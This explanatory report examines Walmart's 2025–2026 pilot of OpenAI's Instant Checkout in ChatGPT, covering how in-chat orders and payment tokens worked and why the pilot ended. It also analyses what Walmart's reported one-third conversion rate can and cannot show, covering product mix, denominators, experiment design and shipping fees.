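# Conversion rates in Walmart's ChatGPT Instant Checkout pilot

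## What did Walmart try in ChatGPT, and when did it stop?

From November 2025 until March 2026, Walmart offered about 200,000 products for sale inside ChatGPT through Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI had launched in September 2025. Shoppers could find a product and pay for it in the chat without opening Walmart's website or app. In March 2026 Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive who runs its work on AI and product design, disclosed that products sold this way had converted at one third the rate of products that linked to Walmart's own site. That month Walmart moved to its own shopping assistant, Sparky, and OpenAI was withdrawing Instant Checkout from other merchants too.

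A conversion rate is the share of shopping opportunities that end in a purchase. If 1,000 people look at a kettle on a website and 20 of them buy it, the kettle's conversion rate is 2%. Whoever calculates the rate chooses what counts as an opportunity, such as a product view or a site visit, and that choice changes the result. Walmart compared two ways of buying that can follow an identical conversation with the chatbot. In an in-chat purchase, the shopper completes the order inside the chatbot's interface. In a click-out purchase, the shopper follows a link from the chatbot and completes the order on the retailer's website.

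### How an order worked

*Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the OpenAI post that launched Instant Checkout, gives the example of a user asking for the best running shoes under $100. ChatGPT answered such questions with products from across the web. OpenAI wrote that merchants could not pay for a place in these results and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had Instant Checkout turned on, along with availability, price, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller. The feature could therefore affect which merchant a buyer saw.

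If a product supported Instant Checkout, shoppers could tap "Buy" and then confirm the order, shipping details and payment. ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card OpenAI had on file. Everyone else could enter a card or use an express payment service.

Stripe, the payments company that built the system with OpenAI, said it issued a Shared Payment Token once the shopper had chosen how to pay. The token was a digital stand-in for the card that worked only for one merchant and one basket total, and it let ChatGPT start a payment without exposing the shopper's card details. ChatGPT passed the token to the merchant with the order, using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard by OpenAI and Stripe for messages between chatbots and shops. Stripe justified the protocol by saying that chatbots were multiplying and no merchant could maintain a separate connection to each one.

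From there the sale worked much like any other online order. The merchant's system accepted or declined it, charged the payment through its usual provider, calculated the sales tax and shipped the goods. The merchant also handled returns and complaints, because it remained the "merchant of record", the business formally responsible for the sale. In Walmart's case, ChatGPT found the product and passed the order details to Walmart, which took the payment and shipped the order.

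The first version limited retailers like Walmart in two ways. It handled only one item per purchase, though OpenAI said multi-item baskets would come next. OpenAI also shared only the information the merchant needed for the order.

### The fee

Merchants paid OpenAI what it called "a small fee" on each completed purchase. Shoppers paid nothing extra, and OpenAI said the fee did not affect merchants' prices or ChatGPT's results. OpenAI's launch post did not give the rate. Hospitality Net's *OpenAI's Commerce Repositioning* puts it at 4%, but this is an opinion piece, which is weak evidence for the figure, and it does not give the rate Walmart agreed to pay.

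Such a fee gave OpenAI a way to earn money from users who paid no subscription. OpenAI counted more than 700 million people using ChatGPT each week, and it opened Instant Checkout to users of the free plan as well as to subscribers. Stripe called the arrangement "an entirely new revenue model" for commerce through ChatGPT. But the fee was due only on completed purchases. If a shopper compared televisions in ChatGPT and then bought one on a retailer's website, OpenAI earned nothing under this scheme, so it had its own reason to care about the conversion rate.

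At an investor conference on 13 January 2026, Walmart's Danker played down the novelty of paying a chatbot company for sales, comparing it to search advertising, where retailers have long paid to appear when people look for a product (transcript in Walmart's *ICR Conference*, 2026). Danker said the test for both was whether the channel brought in purchases that Walmart would otherwise have missed or merely served people who were coming anyway.

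### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 with American sellers on Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. It said that more than a million merchants who run their online stores on Shopify would follow. Fortune (2025) described the launch as a direct challenge to Google. *How OpenAI and Stripe's latest move could blow up online shopping* (Goldman, 2025) called buying during a chat "a kind of holy grail" for consumers in a hurry.

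Walmart (2025) announced its own agreement on 14 October, two weeks after that launch. It said that its customers, and members of its warehouse chain Sam's Club, would "soon" be able to buy through Instant Checkout. Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, presented the deal as a move away from the search bar and the long list of results.

The pilot began with the first sales in November 2025, and Walmart left it four months later, in March 2026. Search Engine Land's article *Walmart* and Albu's *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026) both give the November date and a range of about 200,000 products. That is slightly more than a single big Walmart store carries, which is between 150,000 and 180,000 items by Danker's figures. It is about one in 2,500 of the nearly half a billion items that Walmart and its outside sellers offer online.

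On 11 January 2026 Walmart announced a partnership with Google to sell through Google's chatbot, Gemini. Fortune (2026) quoted a Walmart executive as saying that the ChatGPT deal was in "very early days". Two days later Danker explained how the Gemini version would differ from the ChatGPT one. When a shopper found a product in Gemini, Walmart's own assistant would open in a window inside the chat, and Walmart would handle the purchase from there. The interviewer suggested that this sounded like version 2.0, with ChatGPT as version 1.0. Danker did not object, and said only that all of these products would keep changing.

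On 3 March Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told a Morgan Stanley technology conference in San Francisco that a checkout has to handle far more than payment, including subscriptions, inventory, shipping and taxes. Danker spoke at the same conference the next day, in a session that began at 6:20 pm Eastern time, according to Walmart's transcript, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026). He called Instant Checkout, which he referred to as "native checkout", the "most rudimentary version" of shopping inside ChatGPT and "a very temporary moment in time". He then said, "By this time next month, you will not see that experience anymore." Sparky would replace it, in ChatGPT as well as in Gemini.

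Earlier in the same session, Danker was less precise about dates, saying that Walmart had "recently launched Sparky inside of ChatGPT". The later passage is more detailed and fits better with what followed.

At 5:20 pm Pacific time, two hours after the session began, the technology news site The Information (2026) reported that OpenAI was scaling back shopping in ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson had told its reporters that checkouts would now take place inside apps that plug into the chatbot. By 6 March, the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026) also had a statement from OpenAI: "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps, where purchases can happen more seamlessly." Each retailer builds and runs its own app inside the chatbot, with its own accounts, basket and checkout. Target already had one, announced in time for the 2025 holiday season, as did the delivery companies Instacart and DoorDash.

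Shopify's merchants, by contrast, moved from in-chat purchases to click-out purchases. On 17 March, Shopify told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that people would still discover its merchants' products in ChatGPT but would pay on each merchant's own online store, which would open in a browser window within the ChatGPT mobile app or in a separate tab on a computer.

Walmart's conversion figure did not become public until 18 March. Danker gave it to the magazine WIRED, whose report PPC Land dates to that day. Other outlets reported it within a week, including Axios in *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*.

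In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, published on 24 March 2026, OpenAI conceded that the first version of Instant Checkout had been less flexible than it wanted. Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find and compare products. OpenAI kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but its new purpose was to bring merchants' product listings and promotions into ChatGPT. Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and several other large chains had already connected to it for that purpose. The same post introduced Walmart's app, which was available first in web browsers and shortly afterwards on phones. The app arrived just under three weeks after Danker had forecast that it would take a month.

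The exact day the old checkout stopped working is less clear. *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, from the research firm Forrester, says OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March for both Shopify merchants and other retailers. But Danker, speaking that evening, described Walmart's products as still on sale through it. Most likely, the decision became known on 4 March and Walmart's listings stayed up for some days or weeks afterward.

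### Who ended the pilot, and was conversion the reason?

Albu notes that Walmart's move from Instant Checkout to its own system coincided with OpenAI's decision to phase the feature out. This timing deserves more weight than it usually gets. The usual account, which Albu's otherwise resembles, is that Walmart tried selling inside ChatGPT, saw poor numbers and left. Search Engine Land's summary also puts the test first, then the "sharply lower conversions", then the move to Walmart's own system.

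OpenAI owned Instant Checkout and was withdrawing it from merchants generally, so Walmart would have faced losing the feature even if its in-chat sales had been excellent. TechInformed found after 24 March that OpenAI's merchant documentation still described Instant Checkout as available to "approved partners". A partner of Walmart's size might have been able to negotiate to stay, or the page may have been out of date, but Walmart's public statements suggest it was leaving.

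Walmart had reasons to leave Instant Checkout that did not depend on the conversion rate. In January, Danker said that with the Gemini design Walmart was "actually not receiving just orders" but customers in the middle of placing one, so it could offer them other products and their membership benefits. Instant Checkout sent Walmart only completed orders, one item at a time. Danker said this about two months into the ChatGPT pilot, and the Google deal must have taken time to negotiate, so Walmart probably settled on the new design before it had much sales data from the old one.

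Advertising was another reason. Brands pay Walmart to promote their products to its shoppers, and Danker told the Morgan Stanley audience that Walmart could earn this revenue wherever it helped choose which products people see and in what order. ChatGPT made that choice under Instant Checkout, but with Sparky in the ChatGPT window, Walmart would make it again once a shopper had tapped on a product. A retailer with a large advertising business would want that control back even if in-chat and click-out purchases had converted equally well.

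Danker announced the end of native checkout on 4 March, two weeks before the conversion figure appeared in print, and the transcript of the announcement contains no conversion rate for ChatGPT. When the interviewer asked directly whether selling inside ChatGPT would cut Walmart off from its customers, Danker answered with log-ins, shared baskets and memberships. This is only weak evidence that low conversion wasn't behind the decision. Walmart would have seen its own sales data long before the public did, and an executive in front of investors has every reason to talk about the next product instead of the last one's disappointing results. Low conversion may well have hardened Walmart's view, but nothing Danker said in the announcement shows that it was the deciding reason.

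Poor sales may have mattered more to OpenAI. The Information described the reasons for the retreat as unclear, but cited a person familiar with the project who said OpenAI's staff had noticed people researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. This single anonymous source was describing Instant Checkout as a whole, not Walmart's part of it. Few merchants had adopted the feature, either. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*, The Information counted about a dozen Shopify merchants selling through it, while Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30 and rising. OpenAI had promised more than a million. Digital Commerce 360 read the retreat as an admission that stock levels, sales tax and prices change too often for a chatbot company to track on merchants' behalf. Finkelstein had told investors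 something similar the day before the news broke. With so few merchants connected, OpenAI would have lost little fee income by dropping the checkout, however well Walmart's 200,000 products were selling.

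## What did Walmart report, and how much does the figure prove?

Almost everything public about how those 200,000 products sold comes from Danker, who gave WIRED the conversion figure and told both WIRED and audiences at two investor conferences what people were buying.

### What Danker disclosed

PPC Land describes the one-third figure as "three times lower" and presents it as a comparison between two sets of products, those sold inside the chatbot and those that required clicking through to Walmart's website.

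The two best-selling items were vitamin supplements and protein supplements. Danker told investors this on 4 March, two weeks before the WIRED report, according to Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026). He guessed that someone who had just started a GLP-1 drug, the class that includes the new weight-loss injections, "probably" asked ChatGPT what to expect, and that the answer covered sleep, exercise, diet and eventually protein. PPC Land, summarising the later interview, reports this as a pattern among people who had asked about the drugs. Perhaps Walmart learned more in those two weeks, or perhaps the guess was later repeated as fact. Walmart would not normally have seen the conversations, because OpenAI shared only order details.

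Five categories (automotive, beauty, home management, hardware and tools) made up over half of all Instant Checkout orders. The two best sellers, both supplements, fall outside these categories unless Walmart files them under beauty. If it doesn't, supplements and all the other remaining products together made up less than half of orders, so most orders were not for supplements. PPC Land adds that the other successful items tended to cost enough to avoid extra shipping charges or the fee on small baskets.

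The mix differed from Walmart's usual online sales. People who use the search box in Walmart's app mostly buy groceries, and Danker listed bananas, bread, milk and eggs as the top items. For Sparky, he mentioned phone chargers and tyres. According to Walmart's transcript, he had told investors in January that chatbot orders tended to be for things people buy rarely and need to explore first.

These lists describe orders, so they can't show which products converted well. If half of the 200,000 products were car parts, tools and cosmetics, those categories could account for half the orders without converting any better than the rest. Car products may also have done well in ChatGPT partly because they were doing well at Walmart generally. In Walmart's *FY '26 Buyside Investor Call* (2025), held on 21 November, the company's finance chief named automotive among the categories growing by more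 than 40% on its marketplace, where outside sellers list their goods.

Danker's one favourable figure for ChatGPT was that it was bringing Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. He attributed this partly to ChatGPT's heavy users, who tend not to be typical Walmart customers. A higher rate does not necessarily mean more new customers, although PPC Land's heading suggests this by describing ChatGPT as "outpacing" search engines at winning them. To use invented numbers, if 10% of a million buyers from search engines and 20% of 10,000 buyers from ChatGPT were new to Walmart, ChatGPT would have twice the rate but bring 2,000 new customers, against 100,000 from search. PPC Land also does not specify whether the figure covers in-chat purchases, click-out purchases or both, so the figure is weak evidence about the checkout.

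### What the accounts leave out

PPC Land, Search Engine Land, Axios and Albu all repeat the ratio between the two conversion rates, but none of them gives either rate, the number of orders, the revenue, or the number of views or shoppers behind the comparison. They also don't break the result down by week or month, or specify which part of the four-month pilot it covers.

Walmart did not fill these gaps at its investor events. On the November call, in the pilot's first month, Danker explained how a chat about a camping trip might lead someone to buy a tent and a lantern, but he gave no sales figures then, in January or on 4 March. Walmart was not necessarily hiding a failure. The finance chief put the company's yearly sales at about $700 billion on the November call, so a pilot that sold $70 million of goods would have added 0.01%, and companies rarely report anything that small to investors.

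Without the two conversion rates, a threefold gap could mean very different things. The in-chat rate might have been 0.1% and the click-out rate 0.3%, in which case hardly anyone bought by either route. Or the rates might have been 5% and 15%, with one in-chat view in twenty leading to a sale. A retailer would probably close the in-chat checkout in the first case and try to fix it in the second.

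The missing counts matter because ratios from small samples are unreliable. If 10 in-chat orders and 30 click-out orders each came from 1,000 views (invented numbers again), the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two conversion rates would run from about 1.5 to about 6. With 1,000 and 3,000 orders from 100,000 views each, it would narrow to between 2.8 and 3.2. Because Walmart is so large and the pilot ran through the Christmas season, chance is probably the smallest problem with this figure, but nobody outside the two companies can check.

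Repetition across articles doesn't make the figure more reliable, because they all trace back to the same interview. Danny Goodwin wrote both Search Engine Land's article and MarTech's, *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website*, and the two sites have the same owner.

### What "three times lower" means

The phrase is awkward because subtracting three times an amount leaves a negative number. Search Engine Land's "one-third" is clearer. If 10,000 views of click-out products led to 300 orders, the same number of views of in-chat products would lead to 100, a rate 67% lower. Goodwin's "about 66%" is the same two-thirds, rounded down. Danker's "three times" is surely rounded too. If the true gap was between 2.5 and 3.5 times, the in-chat rate was between 60% and 71% lower.

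Walmart could have received more orders through in-chat checkout even though its conversion rate was one third of the click-out rate, because the number of orders also depends on how often ChatGPT showed each type of product. For example, if ChatGPT showed in-chat products 50,000 times and click-out products 10,000 times, conversion rates of 1% and 3% would give 500 in-chat orders and 300 click-out orders.

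Some of the reporting also blurs what Walmart compared. Walmart compared the conversion rate for checkout inside ChatGPT with the rate for people who clicked out of ChatGPT to its website, so shoppers who went to the site directly were in neither group. The headlines at Search Engine Land and MarTech compare ChatGPT's checkout with Walmart's "website", which could suggest everyone who shops there. Axios writes of conversion rates for "purchases completed directly inside ChatGPT", but a completed purchase has already converted, so the rate must describe a larger group that includes people who didn't buy.

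A more serious error is to report the gap as a decline. Albu's article, published by the payments news site The Paypers, correctly describes in-chat conversion as roughly three times lower than click-out conversion. But the page's description, the short text a site supplies for search results and link previews, says Walmart ended the pilot "after conversion rates fell sharply". Nothing in the article supports this. To show a fall, Walmart would have had to publish in-chat rates for at least two periods, and none of these accounts contains them.

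The gap is as consistent with a rising in-chat conversion rate as with a falling one. If in-chat conversion had doubled from 0.5% in November to 1% in February while click-out conversion doubled from 1.5% to 3%, in-chat purchases would have converted at one third of the click-out rate in both months. A falling rate would suggest that shoppers tried the checkout and lost interest, or that something in it broke, whereas explaining a gap requires comparing the two routes and the shoppers and products on them.

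### Different products

Goodwin infers a cause from Walmart's comparison, writing that "moving checkout into the AI interface reduced conversion rates by about 66%." That follows only if the two groups were alike in everything except the checkout. Otherwise some or all of the gap may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who or what is in each group rather than from the checkout.

The products, at least, differed between the two checkouts. The in-chat range was a tiny part of what Walmart sells online, so shoppers could buy most of its goods only on its own site or app. Televisions seem to have been among the goods Walmart kept out of the in-chat checkout. PPC Land does not say so directly, but it reports that Walmart already knew a one-item checkout suited televisions badly, because nobody would remind the buyer to add an HDMI cable. In January, when the interviewer asked what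 people were buying through the chatbots, Danker gave the example of someone working out which television would fit a wall and work with a games console. If ChatGPT was producing television orders and the in-chat checkout did not offer televisions, those orders were click-out purchases.

*Walmart makes a second attempt at shopping with OpenAI*, from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, relays an observation by GeekSeller, a company that serves marketplace sellers. GeekSeller noticed that the app Walmart launched in late March showed goods that outside sellers ship themselves, including some without free shipping, and inferred that Instant Checkout had covered a much narrower part of the range. This is weak evidence about Instant Checkout because it is second-hand and based on the later app, but it is consistent with the numbers Walmart gave.

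A difference in products could produce the whole gap. In the invented example below, simple goods convert at 1% and planned purchases at 4%. These rates are the same in the chat and on the website, so the checkout has no effect.

| Route | Views of simple goods | Views of planned purchases | Orders | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-chat | 9,000 | 0 | 90 | 1% |
| Click-out | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30 + 240 = 270 | 3% |

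The click-out route converts at three times the rate of in-chat checkout because two thirds of its views are of goods that sell better everywhere. Moving the in-chat products to Walmart's website would gain Walmart nothing, because they would still convert at 1%.

Differences in product mix could quite easily explain part of the threefold gap, but they would have to be extreme to explain all of it. If the checkout has no effect and the click-out route carries some mixture of the two kinds of product, planned purchases must convert at least three times as well as simple goods to produce the gap. At exactly three times, every click-out view would have to be of a planned purchase. At five times, half would have to be, and at nine times, a quarter.

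With a less extreme mixture, the checkout would account for part of the gap. If only a third of the click-out views were of planned purchases, the click-out rate would be 2%. An in-chat rate one third as high would be about 0.67%, compared with 1% for the same simple goods on the website. The checkout would then have cut conversion by a third, which is half the reduction Goodwin describes.

The product mix could also have made the checkout look better than it was. Someone buying a television may look at ten before choosing one, which gives a conversion rate of 10% per product view. Someone buying protein powder may look at only two tubs, which gives 50%. If the in-chat range consisted of quick purchases like protein powder, it should have converted better than the click-out range. It instead converted at a third of the rate, so the checkout would have done more harm than the headline figure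 suggests. Danker didn't disclose enough to show whether the mix raised or lowered the in-chat rate.

### Different denominators

The protein powder and the televisions also show how much a conversion rate depends on its denominator, the number by which Walmart divided its orders. PPC Land, Search Engine Land, Axios, Albu and Goodwin do not give the denominator for either route. It could be the number of product views, clicks, visits, shoppers or something else, and the two routes may have used different measures.

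If ChatGPT shows a product 10,000 times and 100 people buy it, the conversion rate per view is 1%. If it is a click-out product and a third of the views lead to a click, the same 100 orders come from about 3,333 clicks, so the rate per click is 3%. These numbers are invented but plausible. If Walmart counted in-chat orders per view and click-out orders per visit to its website, two routes with identical sales would show the threefold gap that Danker reported.

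Walmart's two conversion rates may have had different denominators because Walmart can count visits to its own website but probably would have needed OpenAI to count views inside ChatGPT. Those views happen on OpenAI's service, and Instant Checkout sent Walmart completed orders. A careful analyst would have also asked OpenAI for views of the click-out products, then divided each set of orders by its in-chat views. Walmart has many analysts capable of this, but an executive giving a magazine a memorable ratio may not have been quoting their work.

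A different mismatch would make the checkout look better than it was. If Walmart divided in-chat orders by the number of people who tapped "Buy", it would have left out everyone who saw the product and ignored it. People who tap "Buy" are much closer to a purchase than people who follow a link to a product page, so a rate one third as high among those who tapped would be a worse result for Instant Checkout than the same rate among everyone who saw the product.

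Two modest distortions could also combine to produce the whole threefold gap, even if the in-chat checkout did no harm. Suppose the click-out products sell 1.5 times as well as the in-chat products by either route, and half of the people who see them click. If 1% of views of in-chat products lead to an order, 1.5% of views of click-out products do. If Walmart counted click-out orders per click instead of per view, the click-out rate would double to 3%.

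Delayed purchases raise a related problem. Danker told the Morgan Stanley audience that people add things to a Walmart basket throughout the week, and that with Sparky someone might find a product in ChatGPT and finish the order in Walmart's app a day later. Shoppers could do much the same during the pilot. If a shopper saw a drill in ChatGPT and added it to her usual Walmart order that evening instead of clicking "Buy", ChatGPT would have helped to sell the drill, but the in-chat checkout would have recorded a view without a purchase. Had she clicked out to Walmart's website and logged in, Walmart could have connected her visit with the later order. Whether it did so depends on how long after a click it still credited a purchase to ChatGPT, which the accounts don't give either.

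### Different shoppers

Search Engine Land compares purchases inside ChatGPT with what happened "when users clicked through" to Walmart's website, rather than comparing different products. If that wording is the accurate one, the two groups might have seen the same products, and the difficulty in comparing them would be that the people in each group may differ.

Clicking a link takes a little effort, so people who do it are usually more interested than people who don't. In Walmart's January transcript, Danker describes someone who asks ChatGPT how to get red wine out of a carpet, with no thought of shopping, and is offered a stain remover along the way. Many people in that position will read the advice and use something they already have at home. Those who click through to Walmart's product page have already shown that they might buy the remover. Comparing them with everyone who saw a "Buy"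 button would favour the website even if its checkout were no better.

Existing customers may have been more likely to use the website as well. Danker told investors in March that most of Walmart's orders come from members, who pay for benefits such as cheaper delivery. Members who find a product in ChatGPT have more reason than people without a Walmart account to open Walmart's site, where their membership applies and they may already have items in their basket. If members clicked through to the site and people new to Walmart stayed in the chat, the website's higher conversion rate would partly reflect members' existing loyalty to Walmart.

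This last case may involve both a selection effect and a shortcoming of Instant Checkout. Members may buy more readily than non-members wherever the checkout is, which would be a selection effect. But they may also buy more readily on the website because it applies their discount, which the in-chat checkout did not, and that would be a shortcoming of Instant Checkout. Danker's single ratio combines the two effects, and separating them would require data on members and non-members both on the website and in the chat.

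### How to isolate the checkout's effect

A randomised experiment would deal with most of these problems. ChatGPT would choose one of the 200,000 products as it normally does, then randomly show the shopper either a "Buy" button or a link to the same item on Walmart's website, with the same price and delivery terms. With enough people, both groups would contain similar shares of members, non-members, people just browsing and people determined to buy, and would see a similar mix of products.

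The order of those steps matters because ChatGPT considered Instant Checkout when it ranked merchants selling the same product. Switching the checkout on or off before that ranking could change who saw Walmart's offer. The random draw therefore has to come after ChatGPT has selected Walmart's offer.

Each shopper should also stay in the same group for the whole experiment. Someone who saw a "Buy" button on Monday and a link on Tuesday might start a purchase through one and finish it through the other, and it would then be unclear which one led to the sale.

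In both groups, Walmart would count everyone who saw the product, including people who never clicked anything. This would remove the advantage the website gets from counting only people interested enough to visit it. Walmart would then record whether each person bought the product from it in the chat, on the website or in the app within, say, two weeks. The drill the woman added to her evening order would count as a sale for whichever group she was in. To match ChatGPT users with Walmart customers, the two companies would have to share more data than they did for Instant Checkout, presumably with the shoppers' consent. This may be the hardest part to arrange.

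Finding enough shoppers would be easy. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a conversion rate of 1% from one of 3% would take fewer than 800 people in each group. Distinguishing 1% from 1.2% would take about 43,000 per group, still a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

Such an experiment would measure the effect of Instant Checkout as OpenAI had built it, with one item per order and no Walmart membership. To learn how people feel about paying inside a chatbot in general, Walmart would need a third group that could buy several items per order and use membership benefits inside the chat. If this group bought as often as the people sent to the website, the missing features would explain Instant Checkout's lower conversion rate. If it bought as rarely as the Instant Checkout group, shoppers' reluctance to pay in a chat would become a much better explanation.

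Even without an experiment, Walmart could have improved on a raw comparison by taking products that people already reached through ChatGPT links before November 2025 and checking how their sales changed once they gained a "Buy" button. Similar products that never gained the button would show how much of the change was due to Christmas. The result would still be open to doubt, because Walmart presumably chose the 200,000 products for a reason, but it would compare the same products before and after the change. None of the accounts of Danker's interview mentions such a comparison or any random assignment.

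Danker's figure therefore shows that in-chat purchases did much worse than click-out purchases on Walmart's own measure, but not that the same shoppers would have bought three times as many of the same products on Walmart's website. PPC Land suggests that marketers treat the figure as a benchmark, although the gap could be much smaller, or larger, for a retailer with different products and customers.

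Even so, the checkout probably lost Walmart some sales. Danker blamed its technical limits, especially the limit of one item per order, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky*. His explanation is worth considering because he could see the data behind the ratio, but he was also introducing Walmart's replacement for that checkout at the time, and a poor result for the old version made the new one look better.

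## Why might shoppers have left purchases unfinished?

Danker blamed the one-item limit. Analysts, journalists and other retailers have proposed other causes, including delivery fees, missing features and distrust of chatbots.

Shoppers abandon about 70% of online baskets on average, according to Baymard Institute research cited by the coupon site DontPayFull, so the question is why in-chat purchases did worse than click-out purchases. Walmart has not disclosed at which step people abandoned in-chat purchases. The step matters because someone who never tapped "Buy" may not have wanted the product, whereas someone who tapped it and then left was probably put off by something, such as a delivery fee or a card form. Without knowing how many people left at each step, the only evidence for each cause is how the checkout worked and remarks from people who dealt with it.

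### One item at a time

Danker told WIRED, as quoted by PPC Land, that shoppers feared receiving "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one". A person who wanted protein powder, a shaker and vitamins had to place three orders and could reasonably expect three parcels.

Regular customers had a second reason to hold back. Customers "generally don't want to split the checkout experience", Danker said, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). In his example, someone adds peanut butter to a Walmart basket one day, aluminium foil the next, and a birthday gift the evening before checking out. If that person finds vitamins in ChatGPT midweek, they would naturally add them to the same basket, but Instant Checkout could only sell them as a separate order.

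Almost six months after the launch, *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026) still listed multi-item baskets among the features that OpenAI "has not fully delivered".

The explanation is plausible, but it covers only some shoppers. People new to Walmart had no half-filled basket to split, and someone who needs a single car part expects a single parcel. The explanation should apply best to products people restock with their groceries, such as vitamins and protein powder, yet the two best sellers were supplements. That counts somewhat against it, although supplements might have sold even better in a shared basket, and a best seller can have a poor conversion rate.

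Etsy also sold goods through Instant Checkout. They come from many small sellers who mostly post their own parcels, so a person who buys from two of them expects two boxes anyway. If split baskets were the main problem, Etsy's in-chat sales should have gone well. But a spokesperson told Modern Retail that Etsy had not seen a large volume of sales from Instant Checkout, although it had offered millions of items there, and attributed this to ChatGPT still being a new place to shop. Etsy gave no conversion rate, so perhaps few people saw its products. Even so, something other than a fear of extra parcels was probably holding buyers back.

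### Fees on small orders

Buying one item at a time also makes each order smaller, and Walmart charges extra for small orders. As of March 2026, according to the coupon site DontPayFull, Walmart shipped standard orders of $35 or more free and charged people without a Walmart+ membership about $6.99 on smaller ones, though the fee varied by item and area. A coupon site is a weak source for the fee. The $35 threshold is more certain because Walmart referred to a "standard $35 minimum basket fee" in an April 2025 note added to Ward's *Customers Paying with SNAP Can Now Use Pickup at Nearly 3,000 Stores* (2020), a post about grocery pickup and delivery.

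Suppose a shopper without a membership wants a $28 tub of protein powder and a $15 bottle of vitamins. The prices are invented, and the example leaves out sales tax.

| Purchase | Goods | Shipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder alone | $28.00 | $6.99 | $34.99 |
| Vitamins alone | $15.00 | $6.99 | $21.99 |
| Both, as two in-chat purchases | $43.00 | $13.98 | $56.98 |
| Both, in one basket on Walmart's website | $43.00 | $0 | $43.00 |

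Splitting the order adds almost a third to the price of the goods. Even a shopper who wants only the powder does better on the website. Adding a $7 item there brings the basket to $35, which qualifies for free shipping, so the shopper gets both items for one cent more than the powder and its shipping would have cost. DontPayFull says it sees many people add items to bring their baskets to exactly $35. Shoppers couldn't do this in Instant Checkout because it allowed only one item per order.

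The example assumes that ChatGPT orders carried Walmart's ordinary shipping fee. None of the accounts of the pilot gives the actual amount, though PPC Land mentions "added shipping or small-basket fees".

Members may have had even more reason to leave the chat. Since December 2020, Walmart has shipped members' website orders free with no minimum (Walmart, 2020). Danker told investors that Sparky would recognise members "so they can get great fees", which implies Instant Checkout did not. If so, a member would have paid $6.99 to ship a tub of powder that would have shipped free from Walmart's website.

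Free delivery from a local store, by contrast, often requires a minimum order, such as $35, according to Walmart's April 2026 reply to a customer on its app's Google Play page. A member ordering one tub from a store could therefore pay extra on the website too, unless she added it to her grocery order.

The sales pattern supports the fee explanation. PPC Land reports that, apart from supplements, the items that sold well tended to cost enough to avoid the extra charges. Walmart has disclosed no evidence as direct for the other proposed causes. But people also research expensive goods more carefully, so these items might have sold well in ChatGPT even if delivery had been free on everything. The supplements also fit the fee explanation less well, because many vitamins and protein supplements cost less than $35.

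Walmart could test the explanation by comparing conversion rates for products priced just below and just above the $35 threshold. Hardly anyone researches a $37 set of drill bits more carefully than a $33 set, and split baskets or distrust of chatbots wouldn't cause a jump at $35 either, so a jump there would point to the fee.

### Saved details and missing features

Many Walmart customers have a card and an address saved in their accounts. Instant Checkout did not use them, so people without a ChatGPT subscription might have to type in a card again, and shoppers may give up when they have more fields to fill in on a phone. Danker did not blame typing for the low conversion rate. But when he described how Sparky would improve on native checkout, he first said that customers would be "logged in at that point", according to Walmart's transcript. In its March post, OpenAI likewise introduced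 Walmart's new app by mentioning its support for "account linking, loyalty and Walmart payments".

Those additions suggest what the two companies thought was missing, but they are weak evidence of what bothered shoppers. People without a Walmart account also had to enter their details when buying on the website. ChatGPT subscribers with a saved card may have found it quicker to buy in the chat. If typing was the problem, the website's advantage should have been smaller among subscribers than among free users. The two companies could check this by combining their records.

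Instant Checkout also lacked other features. In October 2025, before Walmart's pilot began, an unnamed executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout would need features including live stock information, coupons, promotions, loyalty benefits, store pickup and the collection of customer data to be "ready for prime time". Modern Retail wrote in March that Instant Checkout "never got there".

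The executive drew up this list before the poor results came in, so it was not invented afterwards to excuse them. But it lists what a retailer wants, and one item, collecting more data about shoppers, does nothing for the shoppers themselves. Its absence would not explain why they left purchases unfinished.

Shoppers could well have left a purchase unfinished because they wanted to use a coupon or pick up the order. A shopper with a coupon pays less on the website, and someone who needs a drill today may want to collect it from a store. DontPayFull says Walmart usually has pickup orders ready within four hours and sets no minimum, although Walmart's April 2025 note suggests that small pickup orders can incur the basket fee. Walmart has more than 4,600 stores in the United States, so it had more to lose from the absence of pickup than a retailer that sells only online.

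Poor stock information can stop a purchase. Forrester called inventory management "disastrously absent" from the plans for selling through chatbots. Chatbots took product data from merchants' websites or from feeds, and some displayed goods that were out of stock or that the merchant had never meant to sell through a chatbot. If a shopper chose one of these, the merchant would have to decline the order or disappoint the buyer later. But Forrester was describing the industry and gave no count of failed orders. Danker's published remarks about the pilot do not mention stock problems, so this is a weaker explanation for Walmart's result than the basket or the fees.

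### Trust in a chatbot with payment

PPC Land attributes part of the gap to distrust, arguing that a familiar retail website reassures shoppers in a way that a checkout inside a chatbot does not. This is the publication's own interpretation. In the remarks it quotes, Danker discusses parcels and baskets and does not say that shoppers were afraid to give ChatGPT a card number.

At launch, OpenAI tried to address worries about trusting ChatGPT with a card by asking users to confirm each step and by limiting what the payment token could do. PPC Land concludes from Walmart's figure that these safeguards did not overcome people's hesitation. But sales could also have been low because shoppers who trusted ChatGPT with a card disliked paying $6.99 for shipping.

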